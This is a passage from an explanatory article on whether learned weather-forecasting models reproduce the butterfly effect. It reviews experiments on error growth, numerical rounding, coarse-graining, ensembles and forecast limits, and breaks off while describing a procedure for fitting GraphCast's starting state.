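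Pangu-Weather might have been an exception, so *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) tested six learned forecasters of very different designs.

### Starting from a thousandth of today's error

All the main forecasts start from 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America. ECMWF's data assimilation produces a set of slightly different analyses, and the differences between them represent the uncertainty in the starting state. Selz and Craig shrank five of these differences to a thousandth of their original size. If the wind in current analyses is typically off by 1 metre per second, the five starting states differ by about 1 millimetre per second.

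Selz and Craig started every model from these five states. The learned forecasters were Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast, GenCast, the second version of FourCastNet, and NeuralGCM, the hybrid that solves equations for the large-scale flow. GenCast draws new random noise for every forecast, which would have hidden the effect of a difference of a millimetre per second, so they gave all five GenCast forecasts the same random numbers.

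Selz and Craig also ran ICON, the German Weather Service's solver, with grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. The finest version represents large storm clouds directly, while the others use a parameterization. The coarse versions serve as a control for the smoothness of the learned forecasters' weather maps. Most of these forecasters have a grid spacing of about 28 km, but their maps show much less fine detail than such a grid allows, and the energy they contain at each scale broadly resembles that of ICON at 80 km. Even at 80 km, ICON kept all the signs of the butterfly effect that Selz and Craig looked for, at least qualitatively, so smoothness alone is unlikely to explain why a learned forecaster lacks it.

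### Six signs of the butterfly effect

The most obvious sign is speed. In the finest ICON run, the DKE of the wind at the height of the jet stream grew by a factor of about 100,000 in 12 hours. After about two days, it was doubling roughly once a day, and at that rate the same growth would have taken 17 days. DKE depends on the square of the wind error, so cutting today's starting errors to a thousandth of their size cuts their DKE to a millionth. The first 12 hours of growth undid most of that reduction, leaving an error about a third as large as today's starting errors.

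In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, by contrast, DKE grew slowly from the start or even fell a little, because the networks smoothed away some of the fine detail in the starting states. GraphCast and NeuralGCM had faster early growth, as did FourCastNet and GenCast, though more weakly. Faster early growth is not enough to show that these models reproduce the butterfly effect, because the errors must also grow in the right way, which the other signs test.

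After 12 hours, the ICON forecasts differed most where it was raining, as expected if the heat released in storms drives the growth of errors. Selz and Craig measured this by comparing rainfall where the DKE was in its top quarter with rainfall where it was in its bottom quarter. None of the learned forecasters reproduced ICON's close link between rain and error growth.

Errors of today's size grow in a different pattern from tiny ones, following unstable waves in the jet stream more than rain. The map of differences that grow from a tiny error should therefore look unlike the map from ECMWF's operational ensemble. The correlation between the two maps was only about 0.2 for ICON but above 0.5 for Pangu-Weather and Aurora, so these two learned models amplify a tiny error in much the same places as a large one.

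The starting differences were strongest at wavelengths of around 500 km. Within 12 hours, the peak in ICON had jumped to the smallest scales that the grid could represent, and it then moved back towards larger ones. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, the peak moved to larger scales straight away. In the four models with faster early growth, the peak did shift towards smaller scales, but the differences there stopped growing between 12 hours and three days, at less than a tenth of the difference between two unrelated weather maps. Real differences between forecasts would have kept growing, so Selz and Craig concluded that these were numerical noise.

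A fifth sign is which part of the wind contributes to the growth. In ICON, the divergent wind, which includes the outflow from the tops of storms, contributed more than half of the growth during the first day. In the learned forecasters without noise, it contributed 30 to 40%. This is the roughest of the measures because Selz and Craig had to assume the same layering everywhere. A full calculation requires data on how temperature changes with height, and most learned forecasters give temperature at too few levels.

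The last sign is the limit itself, and testing for it required longer runs. Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with ten sizes of starting error, from today's down to a thousandth of it, and ran each forecast for 45 days. They counted a forecast as useful until its DKE reached a quarter of the saturation level. The finest version of ICON needed too much computing power to run for this long, so they used the 20 km version as the main reference. Its useful range increased steadily as the starting error fell to about a tenth of today's. Further reductions added less, and the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

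To compare models, they summarised each curve in one number:

limit index = 1 − m₁/m₀

Here m₀ is the number of days gained by cutting the starting error from 100% to 10% of today's, and m₁ is the number gained by cutting it from 1% to 0.1%. If the first cut adds four days to a forecast and the last adds one, the index is 0.75. The index is 1 for a model that has reached a hard limit and 0 for a model in which every tenfold cut adds the same number of days. Pangu-Weather and Aurora both scored close to 0.

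The contrast with ICON is limited to about the first 48 hours. After that, DKE grew at a similar rate in every model, so all six learned forecasters reproduced the slower growth through large weather systems, which dominates today's forecasts.

### Fast growth from rounding

Learned forecasters normally run on graphics processors. Selz and Craig also ran three of them on ordinary processors, with the same networks and starting states. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM lost their fast early growth completely, and GraphCast's DKE fell to about a fifth of its previous level. Error growth in the atmosphere can't depend on the computer chip, so most of this growth must have come from the calculation.

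| Model | Processor | Fast early growth | Apparent forecast limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICON, 20 km | Ordinary | Yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather | Graphics | No | None |
| Aurora | Graphics | No | None |
| FourCastNet | Graphics | Weak | Unclear |
| FourCastNet | Ordinary | No | None |
| NeuralGCM | Graphics | Yes | About 17 days |
| NeuralGCM | Ordinary | No | None |
| GraphCast | Graphics | Yes | About 15 days |
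| GraphCast | Ordinary | Yes, but weaker | About 17 days |
| GenCast | Graphics | Weak | Unclear |

The likely cause is rounding, which also separated Lorenz's two printouts. To save time, graphics processors often calculate with fewer digits. A common format called TF32, for example, keeps about three significant digits. It would round a wind of 30 metres per second to the nearest 16 millimetres per second, whereas the starting states in this experiment differ by about 1 millimetre per second. (A network rounds its intermediate results more often than the winds themselves, but the effect is similar.)

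Two winds that differ by 1 millimetre per second usually round to the same number. But about one time in 16, they lie on either side of a rounding boundary, and the difference jumps to 16 millimetres per second. The squared difference is then 256 times as large, so on average rounding multiplies the DKE by 16. If the winds differ by only a tenth of a millimetre per second, they straddle a boundary one time in 160, and the average factor is 160. Rounding can therefore look like the butterfly effect, because it also makes small errors grow faster than large ones. It can also produce an apparent forecast limit, because making the starting error much smaller than the rounding error barely improves the forecast.

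Graphics processors are another source of noise. They may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the last digits of the result, so even two forecasts from identical states can drift apart.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues guarded against both problems in their own tests of Pangu-Weather. They calculated with about seven significant digits and confirmed that identical starting states gave identical forecasts. When they switched to TF32, the forecasts drifted apart noticeably faster.

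GraphCast is harder to explain, because some of its noise remained on an ordinary processor. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026), a benchmark, tested several learned forecasters by adding strong random noise to their starting states. Aurora and a model of the same design as the second FourCastNet removed much of the noise and then produced realistic weather. In GraphCast, the resulting error grew exponentially early in the forecast. A small rounding error might therefore survive in GraphCast but fade in Aurora. The added noise was far stronger than any rounding error, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

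Selz and Craig could not run GenCast on an ordinary processor, so the source of its noise is uncertain. Errors in its forecasts grew weakly at first, and this growth had no clear link to rain.

### Learned ensembles and their small scales

Selz and Craig tested five of the six models in versions that make single forecasts, and ran the sixth, GenCast, as if it did too. Models trained to produce ensembles might do better, since their training rewards a realistic spread. Chen and colleagues examined four of these: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, and the ensemble versions of AIFS and NeuralGCM. Using the same start date, 26 June 2021, they compared the wind at 500 hPa in 50 forecasts from each model with that in ECMWF's solver ensemble over five days.

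At wavelengths of 4,000 km and more, the learned ensembles reproduced error growth well. Those that started with less spread than the solver ensemble caught up within about 12 hours, and their spread then grew at the same rate. In all four, the largest differences gradually moved towards larger scales.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the learned models do not reproduce the fast early growth at small scales well, but the evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a wavelength of about 400 km, the differences within the solver ensemble were already saturated at the start, because today's starting errors are so large. The differences were also saturated in AIFS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast, so there was no early growth to observe. Only NeuralGCM began well below saturation, with less than a tenth of the solver's DKE. Its differences shrank for a few hours and then levelled off too low. This fault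 may be specific to NeuralGCM's design, because it has a coarse grid and its training did not score the energy at wavelengths below about 500 km.

The study's results are clearer on how energy at each scale changes during a forecast. AIFS, FourCastNet 3 and GenCast all had realistic amounts of energy down to about 220 km, the smallest wavelength that Chen and colleagues could analyse, while NeuralGCM had too little below about 570 km. But the amounts changed unrealistically. After four and a half days, the solver had lost energy at small scales and gained it at the very largest, whereas AIFS and GenCast had gained energy at small scales. FourCastNet 3 showed little overall change at small scales, apart from an artificial peak near 400 km. NeuralGCM came closest to the solver, though it lost too little energy at the smallest scales.

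Chen and colleagues interpret the solver's energy loss as a transfer to larger scales, and the networks' lack of such a loss as a fault in that transfer. The measurement alone can't establish this, because it gives only the total change in energy at a given scale. That energy can fall because it moves to larger scales, moves to smaller ones, or is removed by friction. Whichever process is responsible, the energy in AIFS and GenCast changes differently from that in the solver.

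In *A spectral test of the butterfly effect and physical consistency*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in GenCast using forecasts from the whole of 2021, so it is not limited to one June day. GenCast's ensemble spread grew fairly realistically for highs, lows and typhoons, but too weakly at the scale of the whole planet. Below about 400 km, its energy spectrum flattened out from the first forecast step, and energy there increased with time. In the solvers, energy at these scales fell. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an article about the study, attributes that fall to dissipation, whereas Chen and colleagues saw a transfer of energy to larger scales.

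Kim and colleagues also split the wind into a rotating part and a diverging part. At small scales in GenCast, the two were equally strong, as one would expect from random noise, in which neighbouring winds are as likely to flow apart as to circulate. GenCast also produced broad, grainy patterns in place of the sharp edges of the jet stream. Kim and colleagues found the same flat spectrum in several versions of GenCast and in the AIFS ensemble.

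Both models generate their ensembles from noise that is independent from point to point, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use noise that varies smoothly in space. Chen and colleagues suggest that the independent noise may cause the excess energy, and Kim and colleagues suspect that it appears directly in the forecasts. Neither study trained the same network with both kinds of noise to isolate the cause.

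These findings qualify an earlier, more favourable one. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, which presents GenCast, reports that the model's spectra closely match those of ERA5 at one day and 15 days ahead. Even a perfect match would not show whether the winds are arranged realistically. Breaking a photograph into waves, shifting each wave by a random distance and adding them up again produces an image that has exactly the same spectrum as the photograph but looks like noise.

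Selz and Craig point out that Kim and colleagues studied the growth of ordinary ensemble spread, which is much larger than the errors involved in the butterfly effect. Most of the comparison by Chen and colleagues also concerns ordinary spread. The two studies are good evidence that learned ensembles get the small scales wrong, but only indirect evidence about how a tiny error would grow in these models.

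### How strong the evidence is

The case that learned forecasters lack the butterfly effect therefore depends mostly on Selz and Craig's experiment, which ran five forecasts per model from a single start date. They chose the date for its storms, so fast growth should have been easy to find. Their averages also cover the whole globe, including the Southern Hemisphere winter and large areas of ocean.

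Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather more broadly, starting ensembles of 16 forecasts once a month throughout 2020 and 2021. In the 24-hour version of the model, small errors again grew slowly, at a rate that did not depend on their size. In the one-hour version, which Selz and Craig did not test, errors grew quickly at first, and smaller errors grew faster. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this growth "butterfly-like" but do not claim that it is the real butterfly effect, partly because it was not always strongest where it rained. The finding that small errors grow slowly in Pangu-Weather is therefore secure only for the longer time steps that people normally use in forecasting.

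A more fundamental difficulty is that nobody can run the real atmosphere twice from slightly different states. ICON's fast error growth also comes from a simulation, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a learned forecaster isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a solver, because it might have learned something about the weather that the solver gets wrong.

One of their own experiments avoids this problem. They trained several networks on 40 years of weather simulated by PlaSim, a simplified climate model that solves equations, so the solver is right by definition. Tiny errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in PlaSim but not in the networks, so the networks lacked a property of the system they had learned to forecast. The evidence that the real atmosphere shares this property is separate, and comes from Lorenz's theory, the measured energy spectrum and finer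 solvers such as ICON at 2.5 km.

In the experiments, ICON began to differ clearly from Pangu-Weather and Aurora only when the starting error was below about a tenth of the error in today's operational forecasts.

### No butterfly effect, but still chaos

Despite these results, the evidence indicates that learned forecasters are still chaotic, and that a small change in the starting state can substantially change their forecasts. All six models in Selz and Craig's experiment amplified errors exponentially after the first two days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that errors in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather grow like those in Lorenz's three equations, the classic example of chaos, where the growth rate of a small error doesn't depend on its size. Those equations have no butterfly effect in the strict sense either, because they contain motion of only one scale.

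Part of the confusion arises because networks such as Pangu-Weather damp random noise. A chaotic system can do this too. Suppose an error can point in 100 independent directions, and that in each step the system doubles the part in one direction and halves the parts in the other 99. A random error of size 1, spread evenly over all the directions, changes as follows:

| Step | Size of a random error | Size of an error in the growing direction |
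|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 16 |

By the fourth step, almost all of the remaining random error points in the growing direction, and it doubles at every step from then on. The system would look stable to someone who saw only the first two steps.

Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, searched for such growing directions in the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather. They added a little random noise to a starting state, ran the model, and subtracted an undisturbed forecast from the result. They removed the part of this difference that earlier rounds had already covered and used the remainder as the next disturbance. After several rounds, they calculated which combination of disturbances grew the most. These patterns were large, matched the weather of the day,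 and grew from the start of the forecast.

A growing pattern could still be a quirk of the network. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, checked this by transferring such patterns to a solver. They used FuXi, another learned forecaster, and 12 tropical cyclones in the western North Pacific from 2020 to 2023, none of which were in its training data. For each cyclone, they searched for the starting error, within a size limit, that would most change the forecast around the storm five days later. The software used to train neural networks can calculate how a network's output responds to each input, so they could adjust the error step by step in the direction that most increased this change.

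Pu and colleagues then added the same errors to the starting states of WRF, a widely used solver, with a 15 km grid. The errors grew quickly there too, faster than either random errors or the differences between forecasts started at different times. FuXi had therefore learned instabilities that also exist in the solver. Pu and colleagues tested only errors in wind and temperature. They left out humidity, which learned forecasters still handle poorly, so the test provides little evidence about growth through storm clouds, where humidity is essential.

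Some researchers dispute that the butterfly effect is missing. *Butterfly Effect and Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Leung, 2026) reports that small changes in the starting state can alter Pangu-Weather's forecasts of Typhoon Khanun, which followed a zigzag path in 2023. This is good evidence of sensitive dependence, which many people also call the butterfly effect. It does not show that errors grow faster as they become smaller, which is what Selz and Craig tested for.

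Leung also mentions the counterargument that a model without the butterfly effect would wrongly imply that the atmosphere can be forecast indefinitely. That implication is probably wrong for the atmosphere, but it fairly describes how Pangu-Weather and Aurora behave. Having no fixed forecast limit does not make these models any less chaotic, since Lorenz's three equations are chaotic and have no fixed limit either.

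## Why do learned forecasters miss this growth, and does it matter?

Smoothness alone can't explain why learned forecasters miss the fast growth of tiny errors, though the cause of the smoothness may explain it. Researchers first suspected that these forecasters' maps are too smooth to contain the storm clouds in which the errors grow. But the 80 km version of ICON is similarly smooth and still shows the fast growth. Selz and Craig also found that GenCast keeps a realistic amount of energy down to scales of about 300 km, yet tiny errors in its forecasts don't grow the way they do in a solver.

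### Forecasting the average of many outcomes

Most learned forecasters are trained to minimize average error. Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, in *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models*, argue that a perfectly trained network of this kind forecasts the average of all the weather that could follow from its starting data. Averaging preserves large weather systems because their positions are predictable, but it smooths out small, unpredictable features. According to *On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (2026), the average covers the whole range of lead times used in training. A network trained on forecasts up to three days ahead, such as GraphCast, should therefore produce blurrier forecasts than one trained on a single six-hour step.

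A different loss function can remove much of the blurring. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) retrained GraphCast with a loss function that scores the strength of features at each scale separately from their position. The smallest scale at which its forecasts were realistic fell from 1,250 km to 160 km.

Selz and Craig think that the training data matter as much as the loss function. Networks learn from analyses that differ from the real atmosphere by about as much as today's starting errors, or a thousand times the tiny differences in Selz and Craig's experiment. Suppose a storm forms over a town if the humidity exceeds 70%, and then brings 20 mm of rain. The analysis gives a humidity of exactly 70%, with a typical error of 5 percentage points. The storm then has a 50% chance of forming, so the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 10 mm.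 Raising the humidity by a thousandth of its typical error, or 0.005 points, raises the best forecast to 10.008 mm. In the real atmosphere, the same change could make the difference between no rain and 20 mm. A network that barely responds to the change has learned correctly from its data, because the change is far smaller than the typical error in the analysis.

GenCast would forecast either no rain or 20 mm, depending on its random numbers, rather than an average. The tiny change in humidity would alter the result in only about one draw in 2,500. With the same random numbers in all five test forecasts, the storms should be almost the same in each.

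Errors in the analyses can't be the whole explanation either. The networks that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained on simulations from the climate model PlaSim also lacked the fast growth, although their data contained no analysis errors. The data were still incomplete, because PlaSim calculates in 20-minute steps and the networks learned from states 6 or 24 hours apart. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call this coarse-graining, a term they use for removing small or fast motions from the data or leaving out some of the variables. They propose that it causes both the missing butterfly effect and the networks' surprisingly good forecasts.

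### Twelve networks for a toy atmosphere

To test this idea, Hassanzadeh and colleagues needed a system that they could record completely. They chose a two-scale version of Lorenz's 1996 model, whose variables form a ring. Eight slow variables, X, stand for the large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 fast variables, Y, which stand for small-scale processes such as storms, so there are 256 fast variables in all. With the settings they used, the equations are

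dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ

The products of variables represent the wind carrying itself along. The terms −Xᵢ and −10 Yᵢ,ⱼ represent friction, which is ten times stronger for the fast variables. The number 20 is a constant driving force, and the last term in each equation links the two scales. One unit of model time is usually taken to be about five days.

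Hassanzadeh and colleagues solved these equations in steps of 36 minutes and saved ten million states, or about 680 years of simulated weather. They trained 12 networks of the same design, all with a squared-error loss. Six networks forecast forwards in time and six backwards. In each direction, three networks learned from the slow variables alone and three from all 264 variables. Within each group of three, one network used steps of 36 minutes, one used 3 hours and one used 6 hours.

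The forward network with the least information, only the slow variables every six hours, behaved much like the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather. It forecast well, and small errors grew slowly, at the same rate whatever their size. The network with complete data reproduced the fast error growth of the equations, including the faster growth of smaller errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

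The table gives two more measurements. The error after one step is for the slow variables, and the doubling times are calculated from the Lyapunov exponents in the paper.

| Forecast by | Step | Error after one step | Doubling time of a tiny error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, slow variables only | 6 hours | 0.048 | 30 hours |
| Network, slow variables only | 36 minutes | 0.0056 | 27 hours |
| Network, all variables | 36 minutes | 0.038 | 3 hours |
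| The equations | 36 minutes | – | 4 hours |

None of these networks contained the equations. A network can therefore learn fast error growth from examples, at least in a system this small, if the examples are complete enough.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also conclude that training on average error is not the primary cause of the missing growth, because all 12 networks were trained that way and some of them still showed the growth. However, the experiment shows only that squared error does no harm when the data are complete, because each state then has only one possible successor and there is nothing to average into a blurred forecast. Squared error may still do harm when the data are incomplete, as in the example of the storm. Better evidence against the loss function comes from GenCast and a similar diffusion network trained on PlaSim, which don't forecast averages but still lack the growth.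 Missing information is the more likely root cause, and both coarse-graining and errors in the analyses are forms of it.

A network can forecast worse when given more complete data. A network that has only the slow variables learns the average effect of the fast ones on them, much as a parameterization does. It doesn't simulate the fast variables, so errors in them can't grow and spread to the slow ones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues consider this a major reason learned weather forecasts are accurate.

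The table suggests that the complete-data network also lost accuracy because it learned its rule less exactly. A perfect network with complete data would make no error, because the present state determines the next one exactly. Yet after a single 36-minute step, this network's error was already about seven times that of the slow-variable network with the same step. It had to predict 264 variables instead of eight, with hidden layers of the same size. The fast growth of errors probably matters more than the poorer fit, though. If errors double every three hours, an error of 0.0056 reaches 0.038 in less than nine hours, so a better fit would not have kept the forecast accurate for much longer.

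The number of steps doesn't explain the fast growth in the toy atmosphere. More steps could add error, because a network with a shorter step has to run more often to reach the same day, and every run adds some error. But the slow-variable network with 36-minute steps runs ten times as often as the one with six-hour steps, and tiny errors double at nearly the same rate in both.

### Pangu-Weather in shorter steps

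For real weather, coarse-graining is much harder to separate from the number of steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each of the four official Pangu-Weather networks, which forecast 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours ahead, separately and unmodified. With shorter steps, small differences between forecasts grew faster, and forecasts lost skill sooner. The ACC for 500 hPa height fell to 0.6 after 9.3 days with the 24-hour network but after only 2.0 days with the one-hour network. In the one-hour network, the differences grew fastest at small scales, levelled off there first and then spread to larger scales, as theory predicts for the butterfly effect.

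Hassanzadeh and colleagues see this as the same trade-off as in the toy atmosphere, with less coarse-graining in time making error growth more realistic but forecasts worse. But a two-day forecast takes 48 steps with the one-hour network and only two with the 24-hour network. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Pangu-Weather* that they trained four networks to keep the number of steps small, because errors accumulate when a network runs too many times.

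Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that nobody had run the one-hour network continuously before. However, Schreck, Sha and colleagues (2024), in *Community Research Earth Digital Intelligence Twin (CREDIT)*, had already reported that stepping it forward produces dramatic error growth after about 12 hours. They say this growth does not follow the chaotic pattern expected of a physics-based model.

Cai and Lin (2026), in *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, analyse how such errors build up. They write the error after step t as

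eₜ ≈ (J + Jₑ) eₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here J is the atmosphere's own amplification of the previous error, Jₑ is the network's mistake in that amplification, and εₜ is the new error the network makes in this step. To measure the effect of repetition, they compared ordinary step-by-step forecasts from a network called AuroraTW with forecasts that reached the same time in one long step. Errors grew considerably more slowly in the long-step forecasts. They also found that a simple classifier could distinguish the network's output from real ERA5 data almost perfectly after a single step, although the maps looked the same to people. From the second step on, the network therefore works with inputs unlike its training data. Training it further on its own one-step output reduced error growth. Pangu-Weather's networks had no such training.

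The new errors εₜ can explain why the one-hour network loses its skill. They don't directly explain why two nearly identical forecasts drift apart, because both contain almost the same new errors, which cancel in the difference between them. The mistake in amplification doesn't cancel, and it compounds with each step. If each step wrongly enlarges small-scale differences by 10%, 24 hourly steps enlarge them about tenfold, and their DKE about a hundredfold. One 24-hour step with the same fault increases the DKE by only 21%. Repeated steps could therefore produce fast growth as well as poor forecasts.

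Hassanzadeh and colleagues ruled out rounding errors, but their methods section describes signs of other faults. The one-hour network's forecasts can become unphysical beyond 60° latitude, so they left these regions out when averaging the DKE. At the smallest scales, the differences between forecasts also grew larger than the differences between any two realistic weather maps could be. They acknowledge that separating such instabilities from learned dynamics requires further study.

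The toy atmosphere gives little reason to expect what happened with Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's four networks learned from the same variables on the same grid and differed only in their step. In the toy atmosphere, a shorter step made almost no difference to error growth unless the network also had the fast variables. The comparison is not exact, because ERA5 does contain some fairly small-scale motion. NeuralGCM is also hard to reconcile with the coarse-graining explanation. It too moves forward in one-hour steps, but its training covered forecasts up to five days long, and it showed no fast early growth on an ordinary processor.

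A better test would be to train a one-hour network on its own output over many steps, as ECMWF does with the six-hour steps of AIFS. If this recovered most of the lost skill, repetition would be the main cause of the loss. For now, the toy atmosphere is good evidence that missing variables can remove the butterfly effect, but we can infer little from the fall from 9.3 to 2.0 days about how much accuracy real forecasts gain from coarse-graining.

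### Running the weather backwards

A network learns from pairs of states, so researchers can train it to predict the past by swapping the earlier state with the later one. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this. On ERA5, with 24-hour steps, the ACC stayed above 0.6 for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

Solving the equations backwards should fail almost at once. The reason is easiest to see in the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar. Conduction smooths out ripples in the temperature, and a ripple of wavenumber k shrinks as

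e^(−κk²t)

where κ measures how quickly heat spreads. A ripple half as long fades four times as fast. If a long ripple loses half its height in an hour, one a quarter as long shrinks to 1/65,536 of its height. Running the equation backwards for an hour therefore multiplies any measurement error at that shorter wavelength by 65,536, and at still shorter wavelengths the factor is even larger.

Chaotic systems with friction have a similar problem. Forwards in time, Lorenz's three equations stretch a small ball of states at a rate of 0.91 per unit of time and flatten it at a rate of 14.57. Backwards, the flattening becomes stretching, so errors grow 16 times as fast as they do forwards. These errors also push the state off the attractor, into conditions that never occur. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues solved the two-scale model's equations backwards, friction amplified the fast variables, and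 the values reached ten billion within a fraction of a time unit.

The backward networks avoid this because they estimate which earlier state best fits the present one instead of reversing the equations. Their training data contain only states that occurred or that the solver produced. Coarse-graining has also removed the small, fast motions, on which friction acts most strongly, leaving a smoother system that is closer to reversible. The toy atmosphere supports this explanation, since the backward forecasts blew up when the networks learned from complete data.

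Backward forecasts were still less accurate than forward ones, which suggests that the coarse data retain some of the atmosphere's irreversibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues expected the difference to be largest in the tropics, where heating by storms and other irreversible processes are strongest. In the ERA5 networks with 24-hour steps, forecasts of the west–east wind near the height of the jet stream reached 1.9 times as far forwards as backwards in the tropics, and about 1.4 times as far in the middle latitudes. In PlaSim, the difference was also larger in the tropics for this wind, but not for the wind nearer the ground.

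Other tests have shown that networks learn parts of the atmosphere's dynamics. For this reason, Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the idea that networks have learned the weather only as a sequence of pictures, like a film that runs backwards as easily as forwards. The growing error patterns that Pu and colleagues transferred from FuXi to a solver are one example of the dynamics that networks learn.

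### Whether it matters for forecasts

Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask in their title whether the missing butterfly effect is a feature or a bug. For the large-scale weather several days ahead, they consider it a feature. Meteorologists have left physics out of their models before to make forecasting easier. Many solvers, for instance, use equations that exclude sound waves, which take a lot of computation and have almost no effect on the weather. But the small, fast motions that coarse-graining removes have a large effect on the weather, so leaving them out is riskier.

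Selz and Craig see no indication that the missing growth has harmed ordinary forecasts so far, because today's starting errors are too large for it to matter. They name two possible exceptions, heavy storms over North America and tropical storms that move into the middle latitudes. Both are known sources of forecast busts, and errors that spread upward from small scales may matter more than usual in them. Even so, AIFS recently had fewer busts than ECMWF's solver.

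For the same reason, networks gain little today from missing the fast growth of tiny errors. That growth could do the most damage in the toy atmosphere, where forecasts started from exact states. Real forecasts, whether from solvers or networks, start with errors that are largely too large to go through this stage. If starting errors fell to a tenth of their present size or less, the missing growth would become a clear fault, because an ensemble made with such a network would spread too slowly and its forecasts would look more certain than they were.

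### Ensembles, research and climate

Some learned ensembles have too little spread. Chen and colleagues cite tests that disturbed Pangu-Weather's starting state in three ways, and all three ensembles underestimated the forecast uncertainty. Blurring is a likelier cause of the low spread than the missing butterfly effect. When researchers changed GraphCast's loss function to sharpen its forecasts, the spread of its ensembles also improved.

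An ensemble can also have the right spread at every place but the wrong correlations between places. Suppose two neighbouring harbours each have a 10% chance of flooding. The chance that both flood is 10% if they always flood together, but 1% if their floods are independent. An ensemble could therefore give the correct risk for each harbour and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the risk that both flood.

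Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, found a fault of this kind in a diffusion network they trained to forecast sea level at eight tide gauges on the American East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. Its ensemble was better than a random sample of past sea levels for the same time of year at each individual gauge, but worse than that sample at representing how sea levels at different gauges vary together.

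To find out whether more data would help, Howard and Barnes used a single-scale version of Lorenz's 1996 model with 40 variables. They trained networks on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data, and the ensembles remained better at single variables than at combinations. For forecasts five days ahead, the ratio of skill for combinations to skill for single variables was 0.75 for the diffusion network and 0.91 for an ensemble with the same spread that solved the equations. The solver used the exact equations that had produced the data, an advantage no weather model has. A single-scale model has no butterfly effect in the strict sense, so the networks' weakness at combinations must have another cause, and restoring the butterfly effect would not necessarily cure it.

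For research on predictability, the missing growth is a bug, because the forecast limit a researcher found would depend on which network and even which processor they used. Selz and Craig conclude that solvers are more reliable for this question. They also expect the problem to become more important, because learned models need so little computing power that researchers may use them for studies that nobody can repeat with a solver.

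Making learned forecasters reproduce this growth would be difficult. Selz and Craig suggest training a network on ensembles that a solver produced from almost identical starting states, but such a network would be right only for starting differences of that size. Another option is to train on one long, very detailed simulation, whose states are known exactly. Selz and Craig doubt that this is practical, and even if it were, the network would learn to imitate the solver rather than the atmosphere.

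Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that coarse-graining does the most harm in long climate simulations. These run for decades and don't depend on following a particular starting state, so the concern is the other physics that coarse-graining removes from the training data, rather than the lost growth of tiny errors in itself. Developers often train climate networks on simulations reduced to a grid of about 100 km, and sometimes to daily averages. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) stresses that projecting the climate differs from forecasting the weather for longer, because a climate model has to respond in a physically consistent way to conditions that nobody has observed, such as much higher levels of greenhouse gases.

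The evidence is mixed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite work in which simple learned models with missing variables failed to reproduce a system's response to an external change. They also cite a network that learned from the coarse-grained output of a very detailed simulation and closely reproduced the main statistics of the simulation's climate. However, reproducing a climate that is already in the training data is easier than working out how that climate would change.

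## Can forecasts reach beyond two weeks after all?

The usual estimates of the forecast limit come from comparing simulations with one another. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington instead compared forecasts with the real weather. They looked for a starting state from which a machine-learning weather model would have predicted what happened, then measured how far ahead its forecast stayed accurate.

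In *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis*, Vonich and Hakim (2024) first studied the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, one of the most extreme anywhere since 1960. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, started ten days before the peak, had forecast a trough where a strong high developed. When they slightly adjusted the starting state, the model forecast both the high and the heat almost perfectly. By fitting the starting state over longer periods, they could improve forecasts up to about 23 days ahead.

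### Fitting the start to the outcome

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, then applied the method to two starting times on every day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. They followed the same procedure each time:

1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state.
2. Compare the forecast with ERA5 at every six-hour step, and combine the squared errors into a single number, L.
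3. Calculate how L would change if each number in the starting state were slightly different.
4. Adjust all the numbers a little in the direction that reduces L, and run the forecast again.
5. After 100 rounds, lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the adjusted state, with fewer rounds for the longest forecasts.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to

new x = x − η ∂L/∂x

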